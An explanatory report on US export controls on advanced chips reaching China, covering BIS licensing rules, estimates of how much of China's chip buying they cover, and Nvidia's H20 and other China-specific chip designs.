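# US Export Controls on Chips Reaching China: How Much They Cover and How They Are Enforced

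## How US law reaches a chip sold to China

The United States requires sellers to get a government licence before certain computer chips go to China. The requirement applies mainly to the fastest chips, which companies buy to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to sales of almost any chip to Chinese companies that the US government has named. Most of the chips China buys, by number, do not need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods with both civilian and military uses.

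Judging these controls requires knowing how much of China's chip buying needs a licence and how well the rules are enforced after the goods leave the seller. The share of spending that needs a licence differs greatly from the share of units or computing power, because a server full of AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars and the chip in a kettle costs cents. Enforcement depends a good deal on where the chips are made and sold. Factories in Taiwan make most of the fastest chips, and many of those go to buyers outside both the United States and China, in countries where BIS has few or no officers.

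### The goods and the firms

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are the best-known examples, and AMD's MI325X competes with them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report for members of Congress, also counts high-bandwidth memory among advanced chips. This memory is stacked in layers beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

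AI chips run inside servers, the computers that fill data centres. A common server design holds eight GPUs and can weigh more than 100 kilograms. Buyers usually order whole servers, so most of the cases about "chips" involve servers with the chips already installed.

A legacy chip comes from an older manufacturing process, usually 28 nanometres or above. The number is an industry label for a generation of technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation. Legacy chips run car windows, chargers and washing machines.

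Several firms handle an AI chip before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs its chips in California but owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in its foundries, which are factories that build other firms' designs. TSMC or a specialist contractor then packages the processor with its memory. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn build the machines and sell them to cloud companies, data-centre operators or resellers, who may sell them on again. By that point Nvidia can be three or four contracts away from the user.

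### How a seller works out whether it needs a licence

In *Commerce Control List Classification*, BIS tells exporters to establish an item's classification number, where it is going, who will use it and what for. Most US commercial exports need no licence.

The first step is to check whether an item is on the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each entry a code. The most important codes here are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. BIS defines advanced chips by their processing performance and their performance per unit of chip area. An item with another main function, such as encryption hardware, gets a ".z" after its usual code if it also contains such a chip. Goods under the EAR that match no entry are classified as EAR99 and usually need no export license, which gives smugglers a reason to mislabel controlled chips this way. US prosecutors allege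 that ALX Solutions, a California company, labeled controlled AI chips EAR99 and routed them through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026).

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China and also applies the chip controls to Macau.

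The US government can require a licence for a sale because of who the buyer is, wherever the buyer is located. It does this mainly through the Entity List, a public list of foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Sales to a listed company such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip firm, need a licence even for ordinary goods that other buyers in China can get without one.

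The list's weakness is that it covers only the companies it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed partnerships with US suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule within weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

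AI chips are subject to a broader test, based on ownership rather than a list. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirms that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. The requirement dates from November 2023. A Chinese firm's unlisted subsidiary can therefore buy legacy chips freely, but its supplier needs a licence to sell it an H200.

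The last fact is how the item will be used. An item that otherwise needs no licence can require one if the seller knows it is meant for a use such as a weapons programme or certain supercomputers.

Any one of these facts can be enough, as some invented sales show. The position is that of 5 December 2026.

| Sale | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US-made legacy chip to a toy maker in Shenzhen | No | Ordinary item, unlisted buyer, civilian use |
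| The same chip to Huawei | Yes | Buyer on the Entity List |
| Nvidia H200 to a hospital in Shanghai | Yes | Classification and destination |
| Nvidia H200 to the German subsidiary of a Chinese internet company | Yes | Headquarters of the buyer's parent |
| Nvidia H200 to a Japanese carmaker in Japan, for its own use | No | Destination and buyer both outside the controls |

### A licence requirement is not a ban

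In most cases, the seller of a controlled chip has to ask BIS for permission, though news reports often call these chips "banned". Separate rules govern how BIS treats the request.

BIS publishes a review policy for each type of application. Under case-by-case review it weighs the application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial it starts from a refusal, and the applicant has to give it a reason to depart from that. Even this leaves some room: in October 2023 BIS clarified that it can still approve such applications individually. It has used its discretion on a large scale. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest foundry, between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was on the Entity List throughout, and BIS added SMIC in December 2020. (A licence sets what a seller may ship, and actual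 shipments can be much smaller.)

A denial order is the closest thing to an outright ban. BIS names a person or company, and others may no longer supply it with anything subject to the EAR. *Steps for Using the EAR* (BIS, 2017) lists these orders among the regulations' general prohibitions. In April 2018, BIS imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE depended on US chips and halted its main operations within weeks. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty.

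In January 2026 BIS moved applications for H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS kept the licence requirement, so an H200 that goes to China with US approval is still a controlled chip. Counting only refused sales therefore gives a much smaller figure for coverage than counting all sales that need a licence.

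### How the rules apply to a chip made abroad

Under the foreign direct product rule, a Taiwanese factory may need US government permission to sell chips to a Malaysian customer. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* places an item made outside the United States under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Chip designers everywhere rely on US design software, and leading foundries rely on US machines, so in practice the rule covers advanced chips from almost any foundry.

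The rule has several versions, each with its own limits. The version BIS wrote for spacecraft items, for example, covers only goods that match certain codes and are bound for one of a few groups of countries. The Huawei version, from May 2020, applied to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. The version for advanced computing items now applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that scope when it revised the rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

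A seller whose chip comes under the EAR must check the same four facts as an exporter in California to find out whether it needs a licence. BIS cannot send inspectors into a foreign factory at will, but a foundry that ignored the rule would risk losing its supply of US machines and software.

### One chip from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose Nvidia orders an H200 from TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan builds it into a server, and a data-centre company in Malaysia buys the server.

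US export law applies even before a chip is made. Nvidia's design files count as technology under that law, and sending them from California to Taiwan is an export. The AI-chip controls do not require a licence for exports to Taiwan, so Nvidia can send the files without one.

The foreign direct product rule brings the finished chip under the EAR, with the code 3A090, when it leaves the production line. Nvidia is open about what it has designed, but other customers may not be. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei got its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC by ordering through other design firms. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses this kind of problem by requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved or authorised status is a controlled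 data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise by one of the routes BIS allows.

The server maker then installs the chip in a server. The server has its own code, 4A090 or one of the ".z" codes, so the chip is still controlled after assembly. The EAR also govern sales between companies within Taiwan, which count as "in-country transfers".

Shipping the server from Taiwan to Malaysia is a "reexport" or an "export from abroad", and the buyer's ownership affects whether the seller needs a licence. If the Malaysian company has a Chinese parent, the seller has needed one since November 2023. Some companies began to doubt this in 2025, after BIS stopped enforcing a broader rule that by then contained the requirement. Quartz (2026) reported that the May 2026 guidance was relevant to whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end processors through their operations in countries like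 Malaysia. If the buyer was Malaysian-owned, the seller needed no licence until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require one for Malaysia and four other countries, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the US.

Until that date, a server could go from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned company without a US licence application. US customs had no export declaration for it either, because it never left a US port. BIS had to rely on the seller to know its customer. The seller's liability depends largely on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. A reseller with a plausible story and a real address can satisfy a seller who does not look further.

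The EAR still apply after delivery. If the Malaysian company sells the server to another company in Malaysia, that is another in-country transfer. If it ships the server to China, that is a reexport and needs a licence. Shipping it without one is diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a destination, user or use other than the authorised one. The looser policy of January 2026 applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). To qualify for the looser policy, an H200 made in Taiwan must pass through the United States, where a 25 percent tariff applies on entry and an independent laboratory tests the chip.

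The Malaysian company could also keep the server and rent it to a Chinese customer over the internet. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power this way is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position for large volumes of computing power.

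### The rules since 2018

BIS began with individual companies and moved to whole classes of chips in 2022. The main steps are these:

- **April 2018:** BIS cuts ZTE off from US suppliers, and restores its access in July.
- **May 2019:** BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- **May 2020:** BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei.
- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced chips, and computers containing them, to any buyer in China, and adds controls on chipmaking equipment.
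- **October 2023:** BIS catches chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits, and extends the controls to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported to China from the United States.
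- **May 2026:** BIS confirms that Chinese-owned buyers outside China still need licensed suppliers.
- **November 2026:** BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and restricts large-scale remote access by Chinese companies.

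## What share of China's chip purchases is controlled

Neither BIS nor China's customs service publishes a figure for the share of China's chip purchases that needs a licence. Companies, trade bodies and researchers publish estimates, but most measure something else, such as China's share of world chip sales. As a rough indication of scale, Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to stay under the October 2023 limits, came to about 4 percent of the value of China's chip imports in the year or so before April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence for it. Other reasonable choices about what to count give results from about 3 to 13 percent.

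Coverage is the share of China's chip purchases that need a licence. Total purchases are easier to find than the purchases that need a licence, though the total depends on what counts as "China's purchases".

### Which purchases to count as China's

Most people start with customs imports when estimating China's chip purchases, because Beijing publishes them every month. Evertiq, an electronics news site, reported chip imports of $316.6 billion for January to November 2023, or about $345 billion for a full year. That is about two thirds of world chip sales that year, which were about $527 billion. China did not use that large a share of the world's chips, so the customs figure probably includes a good deal of double counting. Customs records a chip twice if a factory in China imports it, packages it and exports it, and a second Chinese firm then imports it again.

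Counting only sales billed to China gives a much smaller total. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chipmakers' trade body, put China at 29 percent of world chip sales in 2023. This measure assigns a sale to China if the seller sends the bill there. A chip billed to a Taiwanese contract manufacturer's head office in Taipei therefore does not count toward China's total, even if it goes straight to the company's plant in Zhengzhou.

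A third approach counts only demand from Chinese companies, which the consulting firm BCG put at 23 percent of the world total in 2020. That share leaves out chips Apple buys for iPhones assembled in China and includes chips a Chinese computer maker buys for a factory in another country.

The market research firm Omdia has used the broadest sales measure, which counts all chips that factories in China build into products, regardless of who owns the factory or where the product ends up. By this measure, China accounts for nearly half of world chip demand.

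Applying each share to the same year's world sales shows the gap between them in dollars. The figures are approximate because BCG and Omdia made their estimates for other years.

| Denominator | Share of world chip sales | Approximate value at 2023 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chip imports recorded by customs | (not a share of sales) | $345 billion |
| Chips built into products in China (Omdia) | Nearly half | $250 billion |
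| Chip sales billed in China (Semiconductor Industry Association) | 29% | $153 billion |
| Demand from Chinese companies (BCG) | 23% | $121 billion |

None of these measures matches the legal test, which covers every buyer in China and Chinese-owned buyers abroad. BCG's measure leaves out foreign-owned buyers in China, and the customs figure leaves out Chinese-owned buyers abroad. An estimate that matched the legal test would need purchasing records from both groups, which nobody publishes.

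The definition of a chip also varies between the measures. Chinese customs data cover integrated circuits, while the industry's sales figures also include simpler parts such as diodes, single transistors and many sensors.

### Corrections to the customs figure

Many of the chips that enter China leave again. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, noted that China's chip imports were still twice its exports in 2024. Subtracting exports from imports would halve the total and double the share that is controlled. That overcorrects, because some of the exported chips were made in China, not imported. It also misses chips that leave inside phones and laptops, because customs doesn't record those as chip exports.

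The correction matters more in 2026 because China's chip exports have grown quickly. They totaled $177.28 billion in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, and $302 billion by the end of September, according to customs data reported in Haberler's *Çin'in çip ihracatı yapay zeka talebiyle 9 ayda 302 milyar dolara ulaştı* (2026). The monthly average rose from under $30 billion in the first half to over $41 billion in the third quarter. Gao Shiwang, the spokesman for a Chinese chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics, said the rapid growth in chip imports essentially mirrors the export boom and does not fully reflect domestic demand, as quoted by 张 (2026) in *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行*.

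**Hong Kong.** Hong Kong counts as China under the US rules but has its own customs service and trade statistics, so a controlled server that stays in a Hong Kong data centre never appears in the mainland's imports. Adding Hong Kong's chip imports to the mainland's would count most of Hong Kong's chips twice, because it passes them on to the mainland. Nvidia avoids the problem in its accounts by reporting China and Hong Kong as one market.

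Chinese companies also buy chips from Chinese factories, and few of those sales require a US licence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put domestic output at about 30 percent of China's chip consumption in 2025. If imports supply the other 70 percent and 4 percent of them are controlled, the controlled imports make up a little under 3 percent of consumption. That share will keep falling as Chinese factories expand, even if the controls and the imports stay the same.

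Chinese customs records servers that hold AI chips as computers. The chips inside them belong in the numerator of a coverage estimate but are missing from a denominator made up of chip imports. From January to October 2025, Guangdong, the southern province with much of China's electronics industry, imported chips worth 1.05 trillion yuan and computers and their components worth 287 billion yuan (Zheng, 2025). Adding all the computer imports would increase Guangdong's denominator by 27 percent, which is too much because they also include ordinary computers and parts.

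### Which sales to count as controlled

A complete numerator would include every chip that needs a licence, whether or not BIS grants one. Analysts usually have to count only the chips sold under licence, the chips BIS refused to license, or the chips China would have bought without the controls.

Licensed sales are the easiest to count because the seller books them as revenue, but they fall as BIS gets stricter. If BIS rejected every application, licensed sales would be zero, which could wrongly suggest that the controls covered nothing. Licensed sales also fall when demand does. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. BIS had begun to grant licences by then, but Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy the chips.

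Licence values are a poor measure of the share of chip purchases that is controlled, because licences usually run for several years and sellers also need them for equipment and software. The licences for Huawei and SMIC in 2020 and 2021 reportedly came to more than $100 billion in about six months. Li, writing for the Chinese trade publication JW Insights, put China's chip imports at $319.67 billion for the first ten months of 2022, which is about $192 billion over six months. Comparing the two six-month figures would wrongly imply that the licences for two companies covered about half of all China's chip imports.

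A count of refusals leaves out sales for which nobody sought a license. A seller facing a presumption of denial may not bother to apply. The count can also include the same demand twice, if one Chinese buyer approaches two suppliers and both apply.

Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 happen to contain a version of all three numerators. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next one. China was importing about $31 billion of chips a month at the time, or $94 billion a quarter. The three amounts are 4.9, 2.7 and 8.5 percent of that. (Strictly, the $4.6 billion needed no licence when Nvidia sold it. It shows what a licensed trade of the same size would have looked like.)

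The $8 billion is a company's forecast of what it would have sold, and nobody can check it. Estimating what China would have bought without the controls means guessing several things at once:

- how many chips Nvidia could have supplied, given that TSMC's factories were busy and American customers wanted the same production capacity
- how much the Chinese buyers would have paid
- how many of them would have chosen Huawei's chips anyway, or been told to by Beijing
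- how much of the demand before the controls was stockpiling

The last of these is a problem for the obvious method, which is to extend the trend from before a rule took effect. Buyers who expect a rule will rush to buy before it starts. The Star's *Chip war* (2024) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to stock up on chips from US suppliers ahead of new sanctions. A trend line that includes those months would overstate what the companies would have bought in normal times.

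Comparing China with places that face no such controls cannot isolate the controls' effect either, because the regions have different industries. In September 2026 chip sales in China were 124.9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to industry association data in 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026). The controls could explain why sales grew faster in the Americas (191.7 percent), but sales grew more slowly in Europe (102.5 percent) and Japan (73.4 percent), even though companies there can buy AI chips much more freely.

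An estimate that counts only AI chips is also too low, because it leaves out ordinary chips sold to companies on the Entity List, which should also count as controlled. The size of the shortfall is unknown, and published customs totals can't be used to estimate it because they list the product but not the buyer.

### Why money, units and computing power disagree

China imported 501.47 billion chips worth $349 billion between January and November 2024, The Star reported. The average chip cost about 70 cents. Assuming an H20 cost $12,000, in line with press reports at the time, one H20 was worth about 17,000 average chips.

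At that price, $18 billion buys 1.5 million H20s. At the 2024 rate, China imports roughly 640 billion chips in 14 months, so the H20s would be about one in every 425,000 chips and about 4 percent of the money spent. Their share of AI computing power would be far larger, because chips made for products such as washing machines add nothing to an AI data centre. The H20 was the strongest data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence, and Chinese buyers got most of their lawful foreign AI computing power from it.

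The share of legacy chips also depends on the measure, though less dramatically. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, they made up about 88 percent of world chip sales by volume in 2023 and 40 percent by revenue. Accurate figures can make the controls look narrow if they count units, or broad if they count computing power.

Money is the sensible measure for most questions about trade, because it measures how much business needs a licence. Computing power is better for questions about what Chinese AI developers can do, but the total must then be measured in AI computing power too, and estimating that total is a separate problem.

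### A worked example: the H20 before April 2025

The example calculates how much of China's chip spending the April 2025 requirement would have covered if BIS had introduced it when the H20 went on sale. The calculation is illustrative and uses rounded inputs, and no agency or company has published it.

1. **Numerator.** Take $18 billion as the value of the H20s that Nvidia sold between their launch in 2024 and the licence requirement. This is a rough estimate.
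2. **Period.** Take 14 months, from early 2024 to April 2025.
3. **Denominator.** Take $31 billion a month for chip imports, just below the 2024 average of $31.7 billion. Over 14 months that makes $434 billion.
4. **Result.** Divide $18 billion by $434 billion, which gives 4.1 percent.

This share can be checked against Nvidia's own quarterly figure. Its $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025 equaled 4.9 percent of China's chip imports, though sales were plausibly above average by then because buyers expected new rules.

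Each line of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| H20 sales of $14 billion | 3.2% |
| H20 sales of $22 billion | 5.1% |
| A period of 12 months | 4.8% |
| A period of 16 months | 3.6% |
| All the H20s arrived in servers, so add them to the denominator | 4.0% |
| Add domestic output (30% of consumption) | 2.9% |
| Subtract chip exports (half of imports) | 8.3% |
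| Use chips built into products in China | About 6% |
| Use sales billed in China | 10% |
| Use demand from Chinese companies | 13% |

The $22 billion case is close to a generous count of Nvidia's sales to China. Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong for its fiscal year to January 2025, including gaming chips and everything else it sold there. Adding H20 sales from the next quarter brings the total to $21.7 billion.

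An error of several billion dollars in H20 sales changes the share by only about one percentage point, but replacing customs imports with another measure of China's demand can triple it. The shares in the last three lines are somewhat too high because they use 2023 sales, and world sales were higher in 2024. In the "billed in China" line, if a server maker in Taiwan paid for the H20s, they would be counted in the numerator but not in the denominator.

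The 4 percent figure covers only one product. It leaves out AMD's chips for China, ordinary chips sold to companies on the Entity List, and the more powerful AI chips that Nvidia did not sell because they already needed a licence. Even if all its inputs are correct, it is not the total coverage of US controls.

### The same sum with 2026 figures

China's chip imports have grown much larger since then. They reached $238.41 billion in the first five months of 2026, up 52.1 percent from a year earlier, according to customs data in Lenta.ru's *Партнер России нарастил импорт чипов на 52 процента* (2026). Imports averaged $47.7 billion a month and reached $56.58 billion in May.

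If Nvidia were still selling H20s at the old rate of about $1.3 billion a month, they would now make up 2.7 percent of average monthly imports over the five months, or 2.3 percent of May's imports. The share would have fallen by more than a third without any change in the rules or in the number of AI chips.

Higher prices explain most of the fall in the controlled share. The number of chips imported rose by only 8.5 percent over those five months, so the average price must have gone up by about 40 percent. AI data centres around the world have been buying memory chips faster than factories can make them, and memory makers have moved production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory. Chinese phone and computer makers therefore have to pay more for ordinary memory, which most buyers can get without a licence. This raises China's total spending on chips, so controlled chips make up a smaller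 share of it.

Growth seems to have continued after May. Customs reported that chip imports rose 56.6 percent in the first three quarters, according to 第一财经's *海关总署：前三季度我国进口存储部件增长1.5倍* (2026). If customs measured that in yuan, as it often does, the dollar increase was larger, because the yuan has risen against the dollar over the year. Exports show a similar price effect. Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) put October chip exports at $39.59 billion, up 137.1 percent. Wen Bin, chief economist of China Minsheng Bank, cited an estimate that export prices had risen by 143 percent, as 张 reported. On those numbers, China exported slightly fewer chips than a year before.

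Subtracting exports makes a bigger difference than it used to. If June's imports matched May's, China imported about $295 billion of chips in the first half of 2026 and exported 60 percent as much. That would put net imports at just under $20 billion a month, and the old monthly flow of H20s would equal 6.6 percent of that amount.

Market forecasts are an even less stable denominator. In July 2026, Omdia raised its 2026 forecast for China's chip market from $546.5 billion to $812.1 billion, according to TechNews' *2026 年中國半導體市場規模上看 8,120 億美元* (2026). A year of H20 sales at the old rate would be 2.8 percent of the earlier forecast and 1.9 percent of the later one.

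The numerator has also changed because BIS will now consider applications for the H200, a much stronger and more expensive chip. At May's import rate, every $1 billion a month of licensed H200 sales would add about 1.8 percentage points to coverage. Sales of about $2.3 billion a month would bring the share back to the 4.1 percent in the H20 example.

### What happened to imports after October 2022

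A drop in total imports might also indicate how much the controls cover. China imported 355.9 billion chips from January to September 2023, down from 416.7 billion in the same months of 2022, and their value fell by 19.8 percent. TelecomLead's *China’s Semiconductor Imports Drop 14.6% in Nine Months* attributes the fall to tighter US controls.

| Period | Value of chip imports | Monthly average | Number of chips | Average price |
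|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2022 | $319.7 billion | $32.0 billion | 458.0 billion | $0.70 |
| January–September 2023 | $252.9 billion | $28.1 billion | 355.9 billion | $0.71 |
| January–November 2024 | $349 billion | $31.7 billion | 501.5 billion | $0.70 |
| January–May 2026 | $238.4 billion | $47.7 billion | 251.0 billion | $0.95 |

The controls cannot account for most of that drop. It was about 60 billion chips, while AI chips sell in the hundreds of thousands or low millions. By Li's figures, the number of chips had also already fallen 13.2 percent in January to October 2022, and nearly all of that decline came before BIS issued the new rules on 7 October.

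Caines, Jeon and Quijano (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, looked at the same question in *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*, using data up to February 2024. They found that China's chip imports fell notably after the October 2022 controls but were still roughly on their pre-pandemic trend. They thought the fall was probably due in part to the business cycle. The pandemic boom in electronics purchases was ending just as the controls began.

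To separate the two effects, the economists compared Taiwan's chip exports to China with its exports to everyone else. A worldwide slump should have reduced both. Exports to China fell significantly more, which suggests that the controls had some effect. This comparison is better than looking at China alone, but China assembles a large share of the world's consumer electronics, so the end of a boom in those goods could have reduced Chinese orders more than orders from elsewhere, even without controls.

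They explained the overall picture by saying that US measures had left China's access to legacy chips largely unaffected and that these chips make up the bulk of its imports, but they gave no percentage. Legacy chips surely make up the bulk by number, but this is less obvious by value, since they bring in only 40 percent of chip revenue worldwide. If China's imports have a similar mix, more than half of its spending on them goes to newer chips.

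Most of those newer chips need no licence for most buyers either. Phone processors, laptop processors and ordinary memory come from modern production lines, but the AI-chip controls do not cover them. The non-legacy share of China's purchases therefore overstates the controlled share. If those purchases matched world proportions, the non-legacy share would be 60 percent by value, more than ten times the H20 estimate.

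China's chip imports recovered in 2024, as expected if the economists' reading is right. In the first eleven months, their value rose by 10.5 percent and the number of chips by 14.8 percent. But some of that growth was the stockpiling that The Star described, so a small part of the recovery may be purchases that would otherwise have been made in later years.

### Estimating exposure from factory capacity

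The research firm Rhodium Group used a different kind of evidence for chipmaking equipment. As with chips, it is hard to tell from trade figures how much of this trade the controls affect. The figures cover machines arriving in China but don't specify which production lines the machines are for, and some machines can make both old and new generations of chips.

Rhodium used the share of chipmaking capacity advanced enough to fall under the controls, at 22 nanometres or below, as a guide to the share of equipment sales they could affect. That capacity was 32 percent of the total, and Rhodium reasoned that factories buy equipment roughly in proportion to what they make, so about a third of equipment sales could be affected.

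This avoids the main problem with counting sales, because the estimate does not drop to zero when BIS refuses licences. The factories still exist and still need the machines. But the result depends on the cut-off the analyst chooses. The October 2022 rules set the threshold for processors and similar logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres, so a cut-off at 22 raises the estimate by including some factories that the rules do not cover. Differences in cost lower the estimate. Advanced production needs more expensive machines for the same number of wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, so advanced factories will account for a larger share of spending than of capacity.

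Installed capacity also reflects past purchases, which can differ considerably from what factories buy in a given year, especially just before a deadline. Caines and colleagues found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands rose nearly sevenfold between the announcement of Dutch restrictions in January 2023 and their introduction later that year.

Rhodium's 32 percent and the H20's 4 percent do not contradict each other, because they concern different goods and measure different things. Rhodium's figure measures how much business the rules could affect, while the H20 figure measures actual sales of a single product. Applying Rhodium's method to AI chips would mean estimating how much of Chinese data centres' planned spending was on processors above the BIS limits. That estimate would be well above zero even in a year when Nvidia sold nothing to China.

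### Two ways to read a small share

People who defend the controls can point to a figure like 4 percent as evidence of careful targeting. BIS wanted to restrict the chips that train and run advanced AI, and it did so while leaving China's carmakers, appliance factories and phone assemblers free to buy nearly everything they had bought before. American companies also kept most of their Chinese business. On this view, a share of 30 or 40 percent would be a sign that the controls were too broad.

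Critics can use the same figure to argue that the controls have done little. China's chip imports returned to their old trend within about a year and a half, and by 2026 they were growing faster than 50 percent a year. Anyone who expected the controls to slow China's whole electronics industry would have to call that a failure.

The first reading is better supported as a description of what BIS controls. The rules name a small group of products, and the import figures are what one would expect if the rules affected only those. The second reading wrongly infers the effect on AI from the size of the share. If Chinese companies had been unable to buy any H20s, total chip imports over those 14 months would have been about 4 percent lower, which is less than the normal change from one year to the next. That drop would not have stood out in the customs data, but the companies building AI data centres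 would have lost most of their lawful foreign supply. Finding out whether the controls held them back requires counting the AI chips they obtained, including those that arrived without a licence.

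## The chips Nvidia designed for China

Nvidia designed the H20, the chip in the 4 percent example, to stay just under the BIS limits, as it had done with two other chips a year earlier. A small change in a limit or a chip can move billions of dollars of sales into or out of the controls.

Nvidia had a legal as well as a commercial reason to keep supplying China. After an antitrust review in 2020, Chinese regulators required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, according to the Congressional Research Service.

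### The A800 and H800

In October 2022 BIS required a licence for chips that both had a computing speed of at least 4,800, on a scale explained below, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, had a speed of 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS had set both limits where they would just catch it. The newer H100 was well above both.

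A chip needed a licence only if it reached the BIS limits for both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and left the computing speed unchanged. The modified A100 became the A800, and the modified H100 became the H800, whose computing speed was still more than three times the BIS limit.

Slower links hamper the training of large AI models, which is split across thousands of chips that constantly swap results. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips swap less data, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

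### The October 2023 limits and the H20

A year later BIS dropped the test for link speed and replaced it with a test for how much computing a chip does for its size. The rule uses two quantities:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation
- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same either way. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data. The rule ignores it.)

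BIS added performance density because a limit on TPP alone is easy to get around. A designer could divide an H100 into four small chips, each with a TPP of about 4,000, and sell them as a set. Each chip would be under the TPP limit of 4,800 but would exceed the density limit, because it would have the same density as the H100.

These are the limits for data-centre chips going to China. For chips in the lower two rows, a seller that notifies BIS in advance may be able to ship without a licence.

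| TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Licence or advance notice |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Licence or advance notice |

The A800 and H800 both failed the first test. Nvidia's replacement was the H20, an H100 with many of its processing cores switched off. Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

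| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Chip area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |

The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 limit, and its density is 9 percent below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia met the rule by using a full-size piece of silicon and leaving most of its computing power idle. The chip's large area kept its density down. A chip with the same TPP but an area smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit.

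### Why the H20 was good at running models

Neither quantity in the 2023 rule measures memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from the memory beside it. Nvidia gave the H20 a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

Bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a trained model. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 20.9. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 only about half a millisecond, so for a single user its weak computing speed hardly matters, and it generates tokens about 19 percent faster than the H100.

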